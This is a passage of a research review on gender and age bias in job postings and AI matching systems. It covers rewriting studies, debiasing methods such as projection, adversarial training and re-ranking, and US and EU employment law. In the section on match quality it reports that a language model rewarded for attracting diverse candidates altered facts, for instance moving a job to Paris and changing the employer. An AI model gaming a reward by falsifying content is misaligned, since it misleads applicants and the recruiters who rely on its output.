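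Separating essential skills from optional ones matters because a matching model may give both the same weight. An "Optional" heading helps human readers, but a program that counts keywords would still count the skills listed under it. To prevent this, the platform needs to put optional skills in a separate field that the matching model ignores or gives less weight.

### A posting rewritten line by line

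The table shows a rewrite of an invented posting for a sales job. The request for a young colleague comes from a Dutch posting that Pillar and colleagues quote.

| Original | Rewrite | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Regional salesman | Regional sales representative | Preserved |
| Given the age structure of our team, we prefer a young colleague. | (deleted) | Preserved, since the line says nothing about the work |
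| You are competitive and decisive. | You will negotiate with retailers and can approve discounts of up to 10%. | Preserved if this is what the employer meant |
| You are a digital native. | You will record orders in our customer database. | Preserved if this is what the employer meant |
| 3 to 7 years of sales experience | At least 3 years of sales experience | Minimum preserved, upper limit removed |
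| You must speak German and know our database software. | Essential: German. Optional: our database software, which we can teach you. | Preserved only if the software was never essential |
| You will spend three nights a week away from home. | The job involves some travel. | **Needed information lost** |
| You will carry 20 kg sample cases. | You will present samples. | **Needed information lost** |
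| Competitive salary | Salary: €45,000 to €52,000 | Information added |

The employer should keep the original lines about travel and lifting. Those lines may put off more women or older people, but with the vaguer versions applicants would only find out about the travel and lifting later. If the employer wants the job to suit more people, it can reduce the nights away or provide a trolley, and say so in the posting.

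The lines about personality are harder to rewrite because the editor has to find out what the employer meant. Neither a word list nor a language model has that information, so an automatic rewrite has to either stay vague or include a made-up duty.

An editor also has to decide which words to replace. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025) use the ranking model to identify words instead of relying on a fixed list. They swap the gender in each candidate's profile and estimate how much each word in the posting contributes to the score before and after the swap. They use the results to reorder postings, but an editor could use them to find the words that affect a particular model's scores.

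Adding inclusive wording can also affect scores. In the race experiment by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, some postings included phrases such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome". For these postings, language models acting as recruiters gave White candidates an average score of 7.16 and the other three groups between 8.26 and 8.45. The experiment did not test similar statements about gender or age.

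### Training a model to diversify the matches

Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, trained a language model to rewrite postings so that a matching engine would return a more diverse set of candidates. They first trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write postings from an original text and details such as the job title and location. They then trained a second model to steer GPT-2's word choice.

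GPT-2 gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability. The second model estimates the value *V* of each choice, meaning how much it would help the finished posting attract diverse matches. The system combines the two:

$$P_{\text{new}}\propto P_{\text{GPT-2}}\times e^{\beta V}$$

*β* sets the strength of the steering. Suppose GPT-2 gives "maniacally" a probability of 60% and "dedicated" 40%, and their values are 0 and 0.1, respectively. If *β* is 8, the probability of "dedicated" is multiplied by about 2.2. After both probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, "dedicated" is the more likely word, at 60%. One of the real rewrites replaced "maniacally focused on" with "dedicated to".

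The second model learned these values from a simulated matching engine. The engine used BERT to embed each posting and candidate profile, then selected the 50 profiles with the highest cosine similarity to the posting. It then compared the gender and location of these 50 candidates with a target.

The diversity score is the sum of two Wasserstein distances, one for gender and one for location. Each measures how much of one distribution would have to move to match another. If the only gender categories are women and men, the gender distance is the difference in women's share, so a list that is 30% women has a distance of 0.2 from a target of 50%. The sum should lie between 0 and 2, but the published scores run from about −6 to −23, so they must use a different scale with the sign reversed. Scores closer to zero are better.

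Korkmaz and colleagues also calculated an impact ratio. For each posting, they divided the share of women in the top 50 who reached the top 10 by the share for the group that did best. They did the same for men. The table shows the averages before and after rewriting.

| Candidates | Diversity score | Women's impact ratio | Men's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,300 profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum | −23.48 → −20.17 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
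| 50,000 online biographies | −6.14 → −5.93 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.89 → 0.97 |
| 1 million profiles from a hiring platform | −20.96 → −22.67 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.59 |

The main result, a 14.1% improvement in the diversity score on Hacker News, is weak evidence about gender bias. The profiles did not state a gender and the researchers assigned one at random, so the wording had no real link to the candidates' gender. The improvement could have come from location, or from wording that happened to match particular people, since training and evaluation used the same profiles.

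GPT-2 without steering improved the score by 7.4%, so about half of the 14.1% gain may have come from the rewriting alone. The 14.1% was the best result from seven values of *β*, and the other six gave improvements of 5% to 10%.

The women's impact ratio fell sharply on the biographies, which came from real women and men. But among people with the right occupation, the gap between the shares of women and men who made the list shrank in four of five occupations.

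The test on the hiring platform was the most realistic. The women's ratio rose, but the increase was only weakly significant (p = 0.069), and about one of the ten outcomes tested would reach that level by chance. Women and men had nearly equal ratios before the rewrite, so the increase created a gap in women's favor. The diversity score, which the training was meant to improve, got 8% worse.

The impact ratio also leaves out everyone outside the top 50, so it could stay the same even if a rewrite pushed half the women off that list.

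### Match quality and factual errors

Korkmaz and colleagues conclude that rewriting did not compromise the quality of matches, but their figures are mixed. One measure is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first candidate with the right occupation, so a score of 1 means that such a candidate always came first. It rose slightly for attorneys and professors, did not change for accountants, and fell for journalists (from 0.92 to 0.77) and software engineers (from 0.086 to 0.066). A second measure, based on every relevant candidate in the top 50, fell for all five occupations.

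Some rewrites also changed the facts. One moved a job from Princeton to Paris, and another changed the employer from NVIDIA to MIT. A third reversed a statement that the interns' stipend would not cover travel costs. The diversity score improved in all three cases. Korkmaz and colleagues describe such errors as relatively infrequent among 400 test postings but did not count them. They expect a recruiter to check each rewrite.

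These errors show the danger of rewarding a model only for the candidates it attracts. Moving a job to Paris may well change where the matched candidates live, but it doesn't make the posting fairer. An automatic check of language quality didn't guard against these errors, since it gave the rewrites the same average scores as the originals.

### What a simulated engine can show

A simulation can show that rewording a posting is enough to change a ranking, because the candidates and the engine stay the same. The result applies to a live platform only if the platform's model responds similarly to the words. Jobindex's cross-encoder might respond differently from BERT embeddings, and LinkedIn's summaries might omit the edited words.

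Korkmaz and colleagues say that their engine also simulates people's decisions to apply, but cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a person finds a posting appealing or expects to be rejected. The engine is more useful for discarding bad rewrites before a live experiment.

*Reducing Gender Bias in LinkedIn Job Ads* (2025), a thesis at the Belgian university UCLouvain, used a neural network to replace gendered words with more neutral ones. In its simulation, the rewritten postings reached a more gender-balanced group while keeping relevant candidates. This result is more encouraging, but as evidence about live platforms, it has the same limits.

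### How to test a rewrite

A good test changes only the text:

1. **Keep the job fixed.** Someone who knows the job confirms that both versions describe the same duties, pay and conditions.
2. **Keep the candidates fixed.** Both versions are matched against the same CVs, from people whose gender and age are known. These should not be the CVs used to develop the rewrite.
3. **Define who is qualified in advance.** Experts judge the CVs against the job's real requirements, without seeing the rankings.
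4. **Include a control.** A third version paraphrases the posting but keeps the coded words.
5. **Compare match quality and group gaps.** The test should cover many postings, since one can change by chance.

If a language model does the scoring, it should not come from the same family as the model that wrote the text. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model may give higher scores to CVs it has written because they are in its own style, and the same could happen with postings.

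In this invented example, equal numbers of women and men are qualified, and the platform shows the recruiter 20 people.

| Version | Qualified women | Qualified men | Unqualified people | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Rewrite A | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Rewrite B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1.00 |

Both rewrites bring the ratio to 1, but B does so by replacing four qualified men with unqualified people. A is better, although the paraphrase, which removed no coded words, achieved nearly half of A's improvement. The same test works for age by comparing older and younger candidates. *Foundation Models at Work* mentions "young and energetic" as wording that can put off older people, but its diversity score doesn't include age.

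Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose a check that an employer could run on every posting before publishing it. It counts the coded words, has the platform's language model score profiles from different groups, and converts the scores into selection rates. It flags any selection-rate ratio below four-fifths and keeps a record of the results and revisions.

The ratio can depend heavily on the selection cutoff. Suppose four women score 7, 7, 8 and 8, and four men score 7, 8, 8 and 8. With a cutoff of 7, everyone passes, so the ratio is 1. With a cutoff of 8, half of the women and three-quarters of the men pass, so the ratio is 0.67.

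### Whether language models add coded wording

Mujtaba and Mahapatra note that employers also use language models to write postings from scratch. In an early test, described in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022), Borchers, Gala and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write postings for 15 jobs. The title refers to one that began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed". The researchers scored each posting by how often it used words associated with men, and compared the scores with those of 1,275 real UK postings.

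| Postings | Bias score compared with GPT-3 given a neutral prompt |
|---|---|
| Real postings | −15.4% |
| GPT-3 asked for unbiased or diversity-focused postings | −1.3% |
| GPT-3 trained further on real postings | −17.1% |
| GPT-3 trained further on 127 low-bias postings | −41.8% |

Borchers and colleagues found that asking for an unbiased posting barely helped, while a small set of 127 good examples made a large difference. But they used the same score to choose the examples and to judge the result, which favors that method. They did not measure who would apply.

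Later tests also found coded wording. *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student poster by Yanni from the University of Vienna, used the word lists by Gaucher and colleagues to classify 836 postings written by GPT-4 and 839 written by people. The wording was mostly masculine in 78.5% of the GPT-4 postings and 15.1% of the human ones. This gap may be exaggerated, because one extra masculine word is enough to change a posting's label, and the two sets may differ in length and in the jobs they advertise.

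*A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* (2025) compared about 300 AI-written job descriptions with a similar number of real ones. The AI often used agentic language for roles associated with men and communal language for roles associated with women. The problem may therefore be stereotyping by occupation rather than masculine wording in all postings.

A newer model showed a similar pattern in a related task. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 by having it suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The suggested job titles and industries did not differ significantly by gender, but GPT-5 tended to describe women as empathetic and men as strategic. The study was small and did not test how the model writes postings.

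### When AI drafts lose information

AI drafts can also make postings less specific. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) studied an online labor market that offered AI-written first drafts to a random group of new employers in 2023. The AI-assisted postings were more alike. Employers offered the drafts were 20% more likely to publish a posting and received 5% more applications per posting, but they were 18% less likely to hire someone from it.

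In one example, an employer asked for someone to build an Excel database of how often a search term appeared in business media. The AI draft added "attention to detail" and "time management skills", which the employer had not mentioned. Additions like these make it harder to tell essential requirements from optional ones.

In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) estimate that AI-written first drafts of job postings cost job seekers six times the value of the time they saved employers. The experiment did not test rewrites or measure gender or age gaps, but its result is a reason to check that an AI rewrite keeps the details of the job.

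### Claims by companies that sell wording tools

Companies that sell wording tools often report that general-purpose language models do badly. Develop Diverse says that in a study of 1,439 postings, those written by GPT-4 were 29.3% more biased than those written by people. In Develop Diverse's *Inclusive job ads*, a language model's rewrite raised one posting's inclusion score only from 36 to 45. Textio says it found biased language in thousands of workplace documents written by ChatGPT, but that number is hard to interpret without the share of documents affected.

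The first claim is consistent with the studies by Borchers and colleagues and by Yanni, but Develop Diverse chose the measure and benefits from the result. A higher score on the company's own scale is not evidence that more women or older people will apply, or that a platform will rank them more fairly.

AIODP's *AI Language Tool for Inclusive Hiring* (2026) describes a tool from an EU-funded project that looks for five kinds of biased language and suggests alternatives. Evidence of the tool's effects is still needed, since a description of its features doesn't establish them.

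Age bias gets less attention than gender bias. Diversity Atlas' *Research papers* describes a study that trained language models to detect gender and age bias in postings and found a preference for younger applicants. Even after a model detects that preference, a rewrite still has to change who applies or who is matched.

### Objections to rewriting

Changing the words of a posting doesn't change the job. A sales team can be just as competitive after it removes "competitive" from its postings, and an employer that deletes "young colleague" may still reject older people. In such cases, the rewrite would waste applicants' time, which is a good reason not to hide real working conditions. But some stated preferences are flexible. When a Chinese job board removed explicit gender requests, callbacks increased for applicants of the gender the employer had not requested. It is unknown whether removing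 age requests would have the same effect.

Another objection is that the gains are small, as Castilla and Rho found for feminine wording. But gender-fair job titles had a much larger effect in the German field experiment described earlier, and *Gender-sensitive job titles may affect women's interest in job ads* (2024) reports another German study that found an effect in the same direction. Removing phrases such as "digital native" may also have a larger effect.

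Editing a posting takes little effort, so even a small gain can be worthwhile if the facts stay the same. An employer with limited time should start with explicit requests, job titles and age-coded phrases, and leave adjectives such as "decisive" for last.

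## Changing the model or the ranking

A platform that can't make every employer rewrite its postings can still change how its own software processes them. It can delete candidates' gender and age, remove gender from the embeddings, penalize the model for encoding gender, or reorder the finished list. None of these methods changes the posting itself, so they don't help people who read it and decide not to apply.

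### Deleting the fields

The platform deletes gender, date of birth and names from the training data and from the profiles it scores. This should help most where a model relies on those fields, as on the Chinese job boards. Zhang and Kuhn attribute most of the gaps there to matching posting text with declared gender.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CONFIT V2*, trained a model that ranks CVs for a posting, once with candidates' gender in the training data and once without. Men took 75.6% of the top ten places with gender included and 70.4% without it. Only about 15% of the CVs stated a gender, so removing it might have a larger effect on a platform where everyone fills in that field.

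Men made up 72% of the CVs in the data, so the model without gender roughly matched the pool's gender balance. This doesn't show that the model was fair, because the test did not compare equally qualified women and men. Yu and colleagues also added "runner-up" examples to the training, CVs that looked like good matches but not the best, and taught the model to score them lower. With these examples and no gender in the data, men's share of the top ten fell to 66.7%.

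Deleting explicit gender information from a CV can leave proxies for gender in the text. Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, studied 904,576 CVs from a Dutch recruitment company, which had already removed names, dates and addresses. A classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.94. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man, so guessing would give 0.5.) Past work and interests partly explain this result. For example, men outnumbered women by 11 to 1 among people interested in technology jobs.

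*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) repeated the test with nine embedding models on synthetic CVs. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered gender-prediction accuracy from at least 97% to between 75% and 80%.

*Équité dans les recommandations d'emploi* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2023) describes a job recommender, developed with the French public employment service, that does not receive job seekers' gender but does receive their number of children, a proxy that is easy to overlook. A platform could delete that field and lose little. Past occupations are harder to remove because they reveal gender but also show what a person can do. Career length poses the same problem for age, since a CV that lists 30 years of work probably belongs to someone over 45, even without a date of birth or graduation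 year.

### Removing a gender direction from embeddings

If gender corresponds to a direction in the embeddings, the platform can subtract it. It first estimates the direction, for example by subtracting the average embedding of men's CVs from that of women's, and scales the result to a length of 1. Call this unit vector *g*. For each embedding *v*, the platform then calculates:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot g)\,g$$

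The product *v·g* measures how far the embedding points in the gender direction, and the formula removes that much. In the earlier two-number example, *g* is (0, 1). The man's CV at (0.98, 0.20) and the woman's at (0.98, −0.20) both become (0.98, 0), so the agentic posting no longer favors the man.

*D*, the effect of wording on the gender gap, is the change in the posting multiplied by the average difference between women's and men's CVs. If *g* is that average difference, the projection reduces the difference to zero, so no rewording can change the average gap. This holds for the CVs used to estimate *g*, and only if the platform doesn't rescale the embeddings afterward.

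Even when men and women have the same average score, one group can take all the top places. If every woman scores 0.8, while half the men score 0.7 and half 0.9, the men who score 0.9 rank above every woman. The projection also equalizes the averages for jobs where one group really has more of the required experience.

Removing the gender direction can also remove useful information, because the direction usually overlaps with something else. Suppose the first number in an embedding represents nursing experience and the second represents a gendered style of writing. Since most nurses are women, the estimated gender direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing it changes a CV with nursing experience and a neutral style from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The CV's dot product with a posting that asks for nursing experience, also at (1, 0), falls from 1 to 0.64, so nursing experience counts for about a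 third less, for men as well as women.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a projection called SPLICE to limit this loss. It has to satisfy two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{vz}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{vy}=\Sigma_{vy}$$

*P* is the projection, *z* is gender, *y* is the information to keep, such as suitability for the job, and each Σ is a covariance, which measures how the embedding varies with *z* or *y*. The first condition removes the linear link with gender, and the second preserves the link with suitability. When Holstege and colleagues used biographies to predict whether people were professors, SPLICE preserved accuracy better than two older methods, especially when being a professor was strongly linked to being a man. They also proved that this advantage disappears if one retrains a simple final layer without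 restricting its weights. SPLICE is therefore more promising for platforms that compare fixed embeddings directly.

All these projections prevent only linear classifiers, which add up weighted numbers, from detecting gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that gender could still be predicted with 96.3% accuracy from GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, after LEACE, one of the two older methods, was applied. Two stronger methods reduced accuracy to about 53%, close to guessing. But they lowered the embeddings' score on a word-similarity test from 0.70 to less than 0.60, while LEACE lowered it only to 0.69. A cross-encoder or a language model that scores matches could use the nonlinear gender information that remains. Fine-tuning can also shift the gender direction, so the platform would have to estimate it again.

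### Penalizing a model that encodes gender

Adversarial training builds the correction into the model. One network learns to match people with jobs, and a second, the adversary, tries to predict gender from the first network's internal representation. The first network minimizes:

$$L=L_{\text{match}}-\lambda L_{\text{gender}}$$

Training minimizes *L*<sub>match</sub> − *λL*<sub>gender</sub>, where *L*<sub>match</sub> measures the model's matching errors, *L*<sub>gender</sub> measures the adversary's errors in predicting gender, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one representation has a matching loss of 0.40 and lets the adversary predict gender well, with a loss of 0.20. Another has a matching loss of 0.45 but reduces the adversary to guessing, with a loss of 0.69. If *λ* is 1, the totals are 0.20 and −0.24, so training favors the second. If *λ* is 0.05, the totals are 0.39 and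 about 0.42, so training favors the first.

Rus and colleagues used this method on embeddings of CVs and 12 million postings. Their main network predicted which of 21 industries interested each person, and they gave its loss and the adversary's loss equal weight. Their printed formula adds the two losses, but they explain in the text that training maximizes the adversary's loss. They then matched 10,000 CVs with the closest of 23,501 postings that stated a salary. For comparison, they also replaced gendered words such as "she" and "man" with neutral ones.

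| Embeddings | AUC for gender | Yearly pay gap | Industry interests correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | €1,680 | 37% |
| Gendered words replaced | 0.93 | €1,900 | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 | €180 | 21% |

The remaining €180 was not statistically significant. But the last column shows a substantial loss of information. For legal work, the model correctly identified 45% of interested people before the training and 9% after it. Overall accuracy still fell only from 90% to 89%, because most people choose few industries, so a model that nearly always predicts "not interested" is usually right.

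Rus and colleagues had no data to test the quality of the recommendations, which matters because recommending jobs at random would also eliminate the pay gap. Although the overall gap was small, there were larger gaps within industries. Jobs recommended to men still paid €1.87 an hour more in financial services, and jobs recommended to women paid €1.50 more in IT.

Later studies tested the method on synthetic CVs. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* that reducing gender information during training prevented recruitment models from reproducing bias in the data. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared adversarial training with removing gendered words from the text. They trained their models on scores deliberately biased against women, then checked the results against unbiased scores. The table averages their results over the nine embedding models.

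| Text | Adversary | Ratio of women to men in top 100 | Share of best 100 candidates found | Gap between men and women in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.28 | 67% | 54 points |
| Original | Yes | 0.55 | 76% | 31 points |
| Gendered words removed | No | 0.75 | 74% | 16 points |
| Gendered words removed | Yes | 0.76 | 78% | 19 points |

Removing the words worked better than adversarial training alone, and adding adversarial training afterward made little further difference to fairness. With either method, the model found more of the best candidates, so improving fairness did not reduce quality. That result depends on the study's design. The researchers had built the bias into the training scores, so a model that ignored gender was bound to come closer to the unbiased scores.

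A representation may still contain information about gender even if the adversary failed to predict gender from it during training. Holstege and colleagues note that researchers later judged early adversarial methods unsuccessful at removing information. A platform should therefore test the finished representation by training a new classifier to predict gender from it.

### Gender gaps at the French employment service

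Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, had better data on quality because they knew who had been hired. They trained their recommender on hires in one French region between 2019 and mid-2022, using data on 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million postings. It picks 1,000 postings for each person and then ranks them. The employment service was not using it at the time of the study.

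The top job recommended to women paid 2.3% less on average than the one recommended to men and involved 2.9 fewer hours a week. To find out how much of this reflected what people had asked for, Bied and colleagues used the model:

$$Y=\mu(Z)+\tau G+\varepsilon$$

*Y* is a feature of the recommended job, such as its pay. *Z* contains the person's search criteria and qualifications, *G* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and *ε* is random variation. *τ* is the gender gap in *Y* that remains after accounting for *Z*. The estimate includes only people whose gender was not almost certain from their other characteristics, since a man and a woman with nothing in common can't be compared.

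The remaining gaps were 0.4% in pay and 23 minutes a week in hours. Recommendations also fit women's stated criteria slightly less well than men's. But the recommender did not make existing inequality worse. Among people who found work, women were 14.1 percentage points less likely than comparable men to be hired in a male-dominated occupation, but only 5.8 points less likely to have such a job recommended.

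Bied and colleagues then added an adversary to the ranking stage. Recall here is the share of hires in which the job the person took was among the top 20 recommendations.

| Penalty (*λ*) | Women's recall | Men's recall | Adversary's accuracy | Remaining gap in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 33.3% | – | 42 minutes |
| 0.001 | 36.0% | 33.0% | 85% | 6 minutes |
| 1 | 34.8% | 32.0% | 53% | 8 minutes |

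Women lost more recall than men. The weakest penalty achieved nearly all the reduction in the gap with about a third of the recall loss, even though the adversary could still predict gender 85% of the time. How easily a classifier can predict gender is therefore a poor guide to how unequal the recommendations are. The first row comes from the original recommender rather than one retrained in the same way without a penalty, so some of the change could be due to the retraining.

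The gaps did not disappear at any setting. One possible reason is that the first stage, which picks the 1,000 postings, had no adversary.

### Reordering the finished list

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's results without changing the model. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the best-known example, a method for candidate search at LinkedIn. If women are 40% of the people who meet a recruiter's criteria, the first *k* places must include at least 0.4*k* women, rounded down. Men have a minimum too, based on 60%, and each group also has a maximum, calculated the same way but rounded up.

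The software fills the list one place at a time. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, it gives the place to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. If not, it gives the place to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still under its maximum. In this invented example, the two highest-scoring women outside the original top ten score 0.82 and 0.80.

| Place | Women required so far | Original list | Re-ranked list |
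|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 0.91 | **Woman, 0.89** |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | **Woman, 0.89** | **Woman, 0.85** |
| 6 | 2 | Man, 0.88 | Man, 0.90 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 0.86 | Man, 0.88 |
| 8 | 3 | **Woman, 0.85** | **Woman, 0.82** |
| 9 | 3 | Man, 0.84 | Man, 0.86 |
| 10 | 4 | Man, 0.83 | **Woman, 0.80** |

Two women replace two men, and the average score falls from 0.884 to 0.879. This is a real loss only if the scores were right. If the word "competitive" in the posting had lowered every woman's score by 0.05, correcting the scores would put the same ten people on the list without any re-ranking. The highest-scoring woman would then be second instead of third, so re-ranking restores the number of women but not their places.

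LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on a random half of its recruiters. The share of searches that met the minimum for every gender rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 results, the more under-represented gender went from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted did not change significantly. These totals cover all candidates, so they don't show whether women received more messages. LinkedIn then extended the method to all its recruiters.

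The 2019 paper describes what LinkedIn did then, and it is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses the rule. The gaps found in the 2025 audit don't settle the question, because the auditors had to infer people's gender and the rule allows some imbalance near the top of the ranking.

The target can also carry the bias it is meant to correct. LinkedIn calculated it from the people who met the search criteria. If a job posting is used as the query and its wording causes the retrieval stage to miss qualified women, women might make up 30% of the retrieved candidates instead of 40%, and re-ranking would then preserve the 30%.

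Job recommendation needs a different rule because each list of jobs is made for one person. For example, the platform could show equally qualified women and men similar shares of well-paid or senior jobs.

### Comparing the four remedies

| Remedy | Cost in match quality | Gender data needed | Effect on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting fields | Usually small | Only for audits | Weakens the model's different responses to women and men, but proxies remain |
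| Projection | Depends on what overlaps with gender | To estimate the direction | Removes the linear part of those different responses |
| Adversarial training | Small in France, possibly large in the Dutch study | For training | Reduces those different responses, without a guarantee |
| Re-ranking | No significant change in messages at LinkedIn | For every candidate, in every search | None; corrects only the resulting list |

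The measured loss in performance depends heavily on what counts as a correct recommendation. Recall in the French study counts a recommendation as correct if it matches a past hire, so a model's score also falls when it departs from past discrimination. Past hires are also an incomplete measure of what helps job seekers. In two field experiments with the same employment service, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, 2026) found that newer recommenders, including one that combined a job's appeal with the chance of getting it, drew more clicks and applications than the service's existing approaches.

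Making recommendations fairer doesn't always lower their quality. At Jobindex, where recruiters already corrected part of the imbalance in the AI lists, Kaya and Bogers found that fairer sets of candidates did not receive a lower rate of positive replies. But Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024), in *FairJob*, found trade-offs when they tested remedies on data from real job advertising. They had no record of users' gender and had to estimate it. Any platform that deletes the gender field will have the same problem if it later wants to train an adversary or re-rank.

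A sensible order is to delete the fields the model doesn't need, keep gender data separately for audits, and then measure the gap that remains. Re-ranking is the easiest method to add to candidate search because it works with any model. Projection and adversarial training are worth trying if the gap comes from the model's representation, but only with a direct test of match quality.

### Why age is harder

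None of these studies measured whether a remedy reduced age bias. LinkedIn's researchers simulated lists with up to ten groups, such as combinations of gender and age, but the live system balanced only gender.

Age is continuous, so a platform that re-ranks has to divide it into bands. People aged 49 and 51 may then be in different groups, while those aged 51 and 64 are in the same one. More bands reduce this problem but make each group smaller. Five age bands and two genders make ten groups, and a group with 9% of the qualified candidates isn't guaranteed a place until the twelfth. LinkedIn's method is guaranteed to meet every minimum only when there are three groups or fewer, because with more, several groups can need the same place to meet their minimums. Geyik and colleagues offer a slower method that always meets every minimum.

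Projection can treat age as a number, but it removes only a linear relationship. Suppose one feature of an embedding is 0 for people aged 25 and 55 and 1 for people aged 40. Its covariance with age is zero, so the projection leaves it in place, even though it separates mid-career people from everyone else.

A more serious problem is that removing information about age can also remove information about experience, which may be a lawful requirement. If experience has a correlation of 0.9 with age, removing the linear effect of age leaves only 19% of the variance in experience (1 − 0.9²). SPLICE can't always prevent this loss. If the embedding represents age and experience along the same direction, the projection would have to remove that direction to eliminate age and keep it to preserve experience.

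Measuring the gap raises the same problem. The French researchers include years of experience among the qualifications in *Z*. That is reasonable for gender, but in a study of age it would attribute most of the difference between older and younger people to qualifications, even if the model used experience unfairly. Leaving experience out would make every legitimate preference for it look like age bias.

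One partial solution is to tell the model only whether a candidate has the experience the posting requires. If the job requires 5 years of sales experience, the platform can replace each person's total with "yes" or "no". Someone with 6 years and someone with 30 then look the same on that point, although their job histories may still reveal their ages. An employer that needs 15 years of experience would have to put that number in the posting, where applicants can see it.

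## What the law asks of employers and platforms

An employer that limits applicants to "no more than 7 years" of experience may have to defend that limit in court. A platform may have to defend a ranking based on a posting, even if the posting itself is lawful. When an employer wrote the text and a platform did the ranking, a court also has to decide which of them is liable.

### Asking for a gender or an age group

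US federal law bans most explicit requests for workers of a particular sex or age. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from publishing a job notice that indicates a preference based on sex, unless the job really requires a man or a woman. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) of 1967 has a similar rule for age but protects only people aged 40 and over. A regulation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) gives "young", "college student" and "recent college graduate" as examples of unlawful terms, but allows employers to ask for retirees or people over 60.

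EU law protects people of every age. Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination in recruitment, and Directive 2000/78 covers age. Both let employers require a particular sex or age when the job really needs it, and employers can also defend an age limit as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Dutch posting with "a big preference for 45 +" would be lawful under US federal law, but in the EU the employer would have to justify it.

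A job posting can break EU law even if nobody can show that it kept them from getting a job. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer discriminated by publicly saying it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even though the case had no identifiable victim. The Court applied the same reasoning in 2020 to the directive that covers age.

One German posting sought a personal assistant, preferably aged 18 to 30, for a disabled student of 28. The Court ruled in 2023 that such a request can be lawful, as an exception, if it is necessary to protect the disabled person's right to self-determination.

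### Coded wording

The law is much less clear about wording that names no group.

| Posting text | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| "We prefer a young colleague" | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Unlawful unless justified |
| "Digital native" | Unsettled | Evidence of age discrimination in a German ruling |
| "No more than 7 years" of experience | Courts disagree on whether applicants can challenge its effects | Unlawful if it disadvantages an age group without justification |
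| "Competitive and decisive" | No specific rule | Postings must be gender-neutral, but it is unclear whether this covers adjectives |

The EEOC's list of unlawful terms ends with "others of a similar nature", so an older applicant could argue that "digital native" belongs on it. In 2024, a labor court in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, treated the phrase as evidence of age discrimination that the employer had to rebut. The employer couldn't, and the rejected applicant, who was born in 1972, won €7,500.

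Gender-coded adjectives are harder to challenge. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to make job titles and vacancy notices gender-neutral, and member states had until June 7, 2026 to write this into national law. The requirement clearly covers a title such as "salesman", but the directive doesn't define gender-neutral wording. A court may not accept that "competitive" excludes women, especially since the evidence that it deters them is mixed.

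The American posting for a lawyer with "no more than 7 years" of experience led to a lawsuit, *Kleber v. CareFusion*. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the ADEA lets job applicants challenge intentional discrimination, but not the effects of a neutral rule. The Eleventh Circuit had already reached the same conclusion in a case against a tobacco company whose guidelines for screening applications included avoiding candidates with 8 to 10 years in sales.

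### When a ranking discriminates

A platform that scores women lower because they are women discriminates directly. If its model never uses gender but women still do worse, the legal question is disparate impact, which EU law calls indirect discrimination. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets out what a person has to show for such a claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA): a significant disparity, the specific practice responsible, and a causal link between them.

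The hardest part of a case about wording would be proving causation. To show that the phrase "digital native" was to blame, applicants would need something like *D*, the effect of the wording on the gap between age groups, which only the platform can easily measure.

Under the ADEA, the employer can still defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than business necessity, the defense under Title VII. An experience requirement that disadvantages one age group may therefore be lawful even when a similar rule that disadvantages women would not be.

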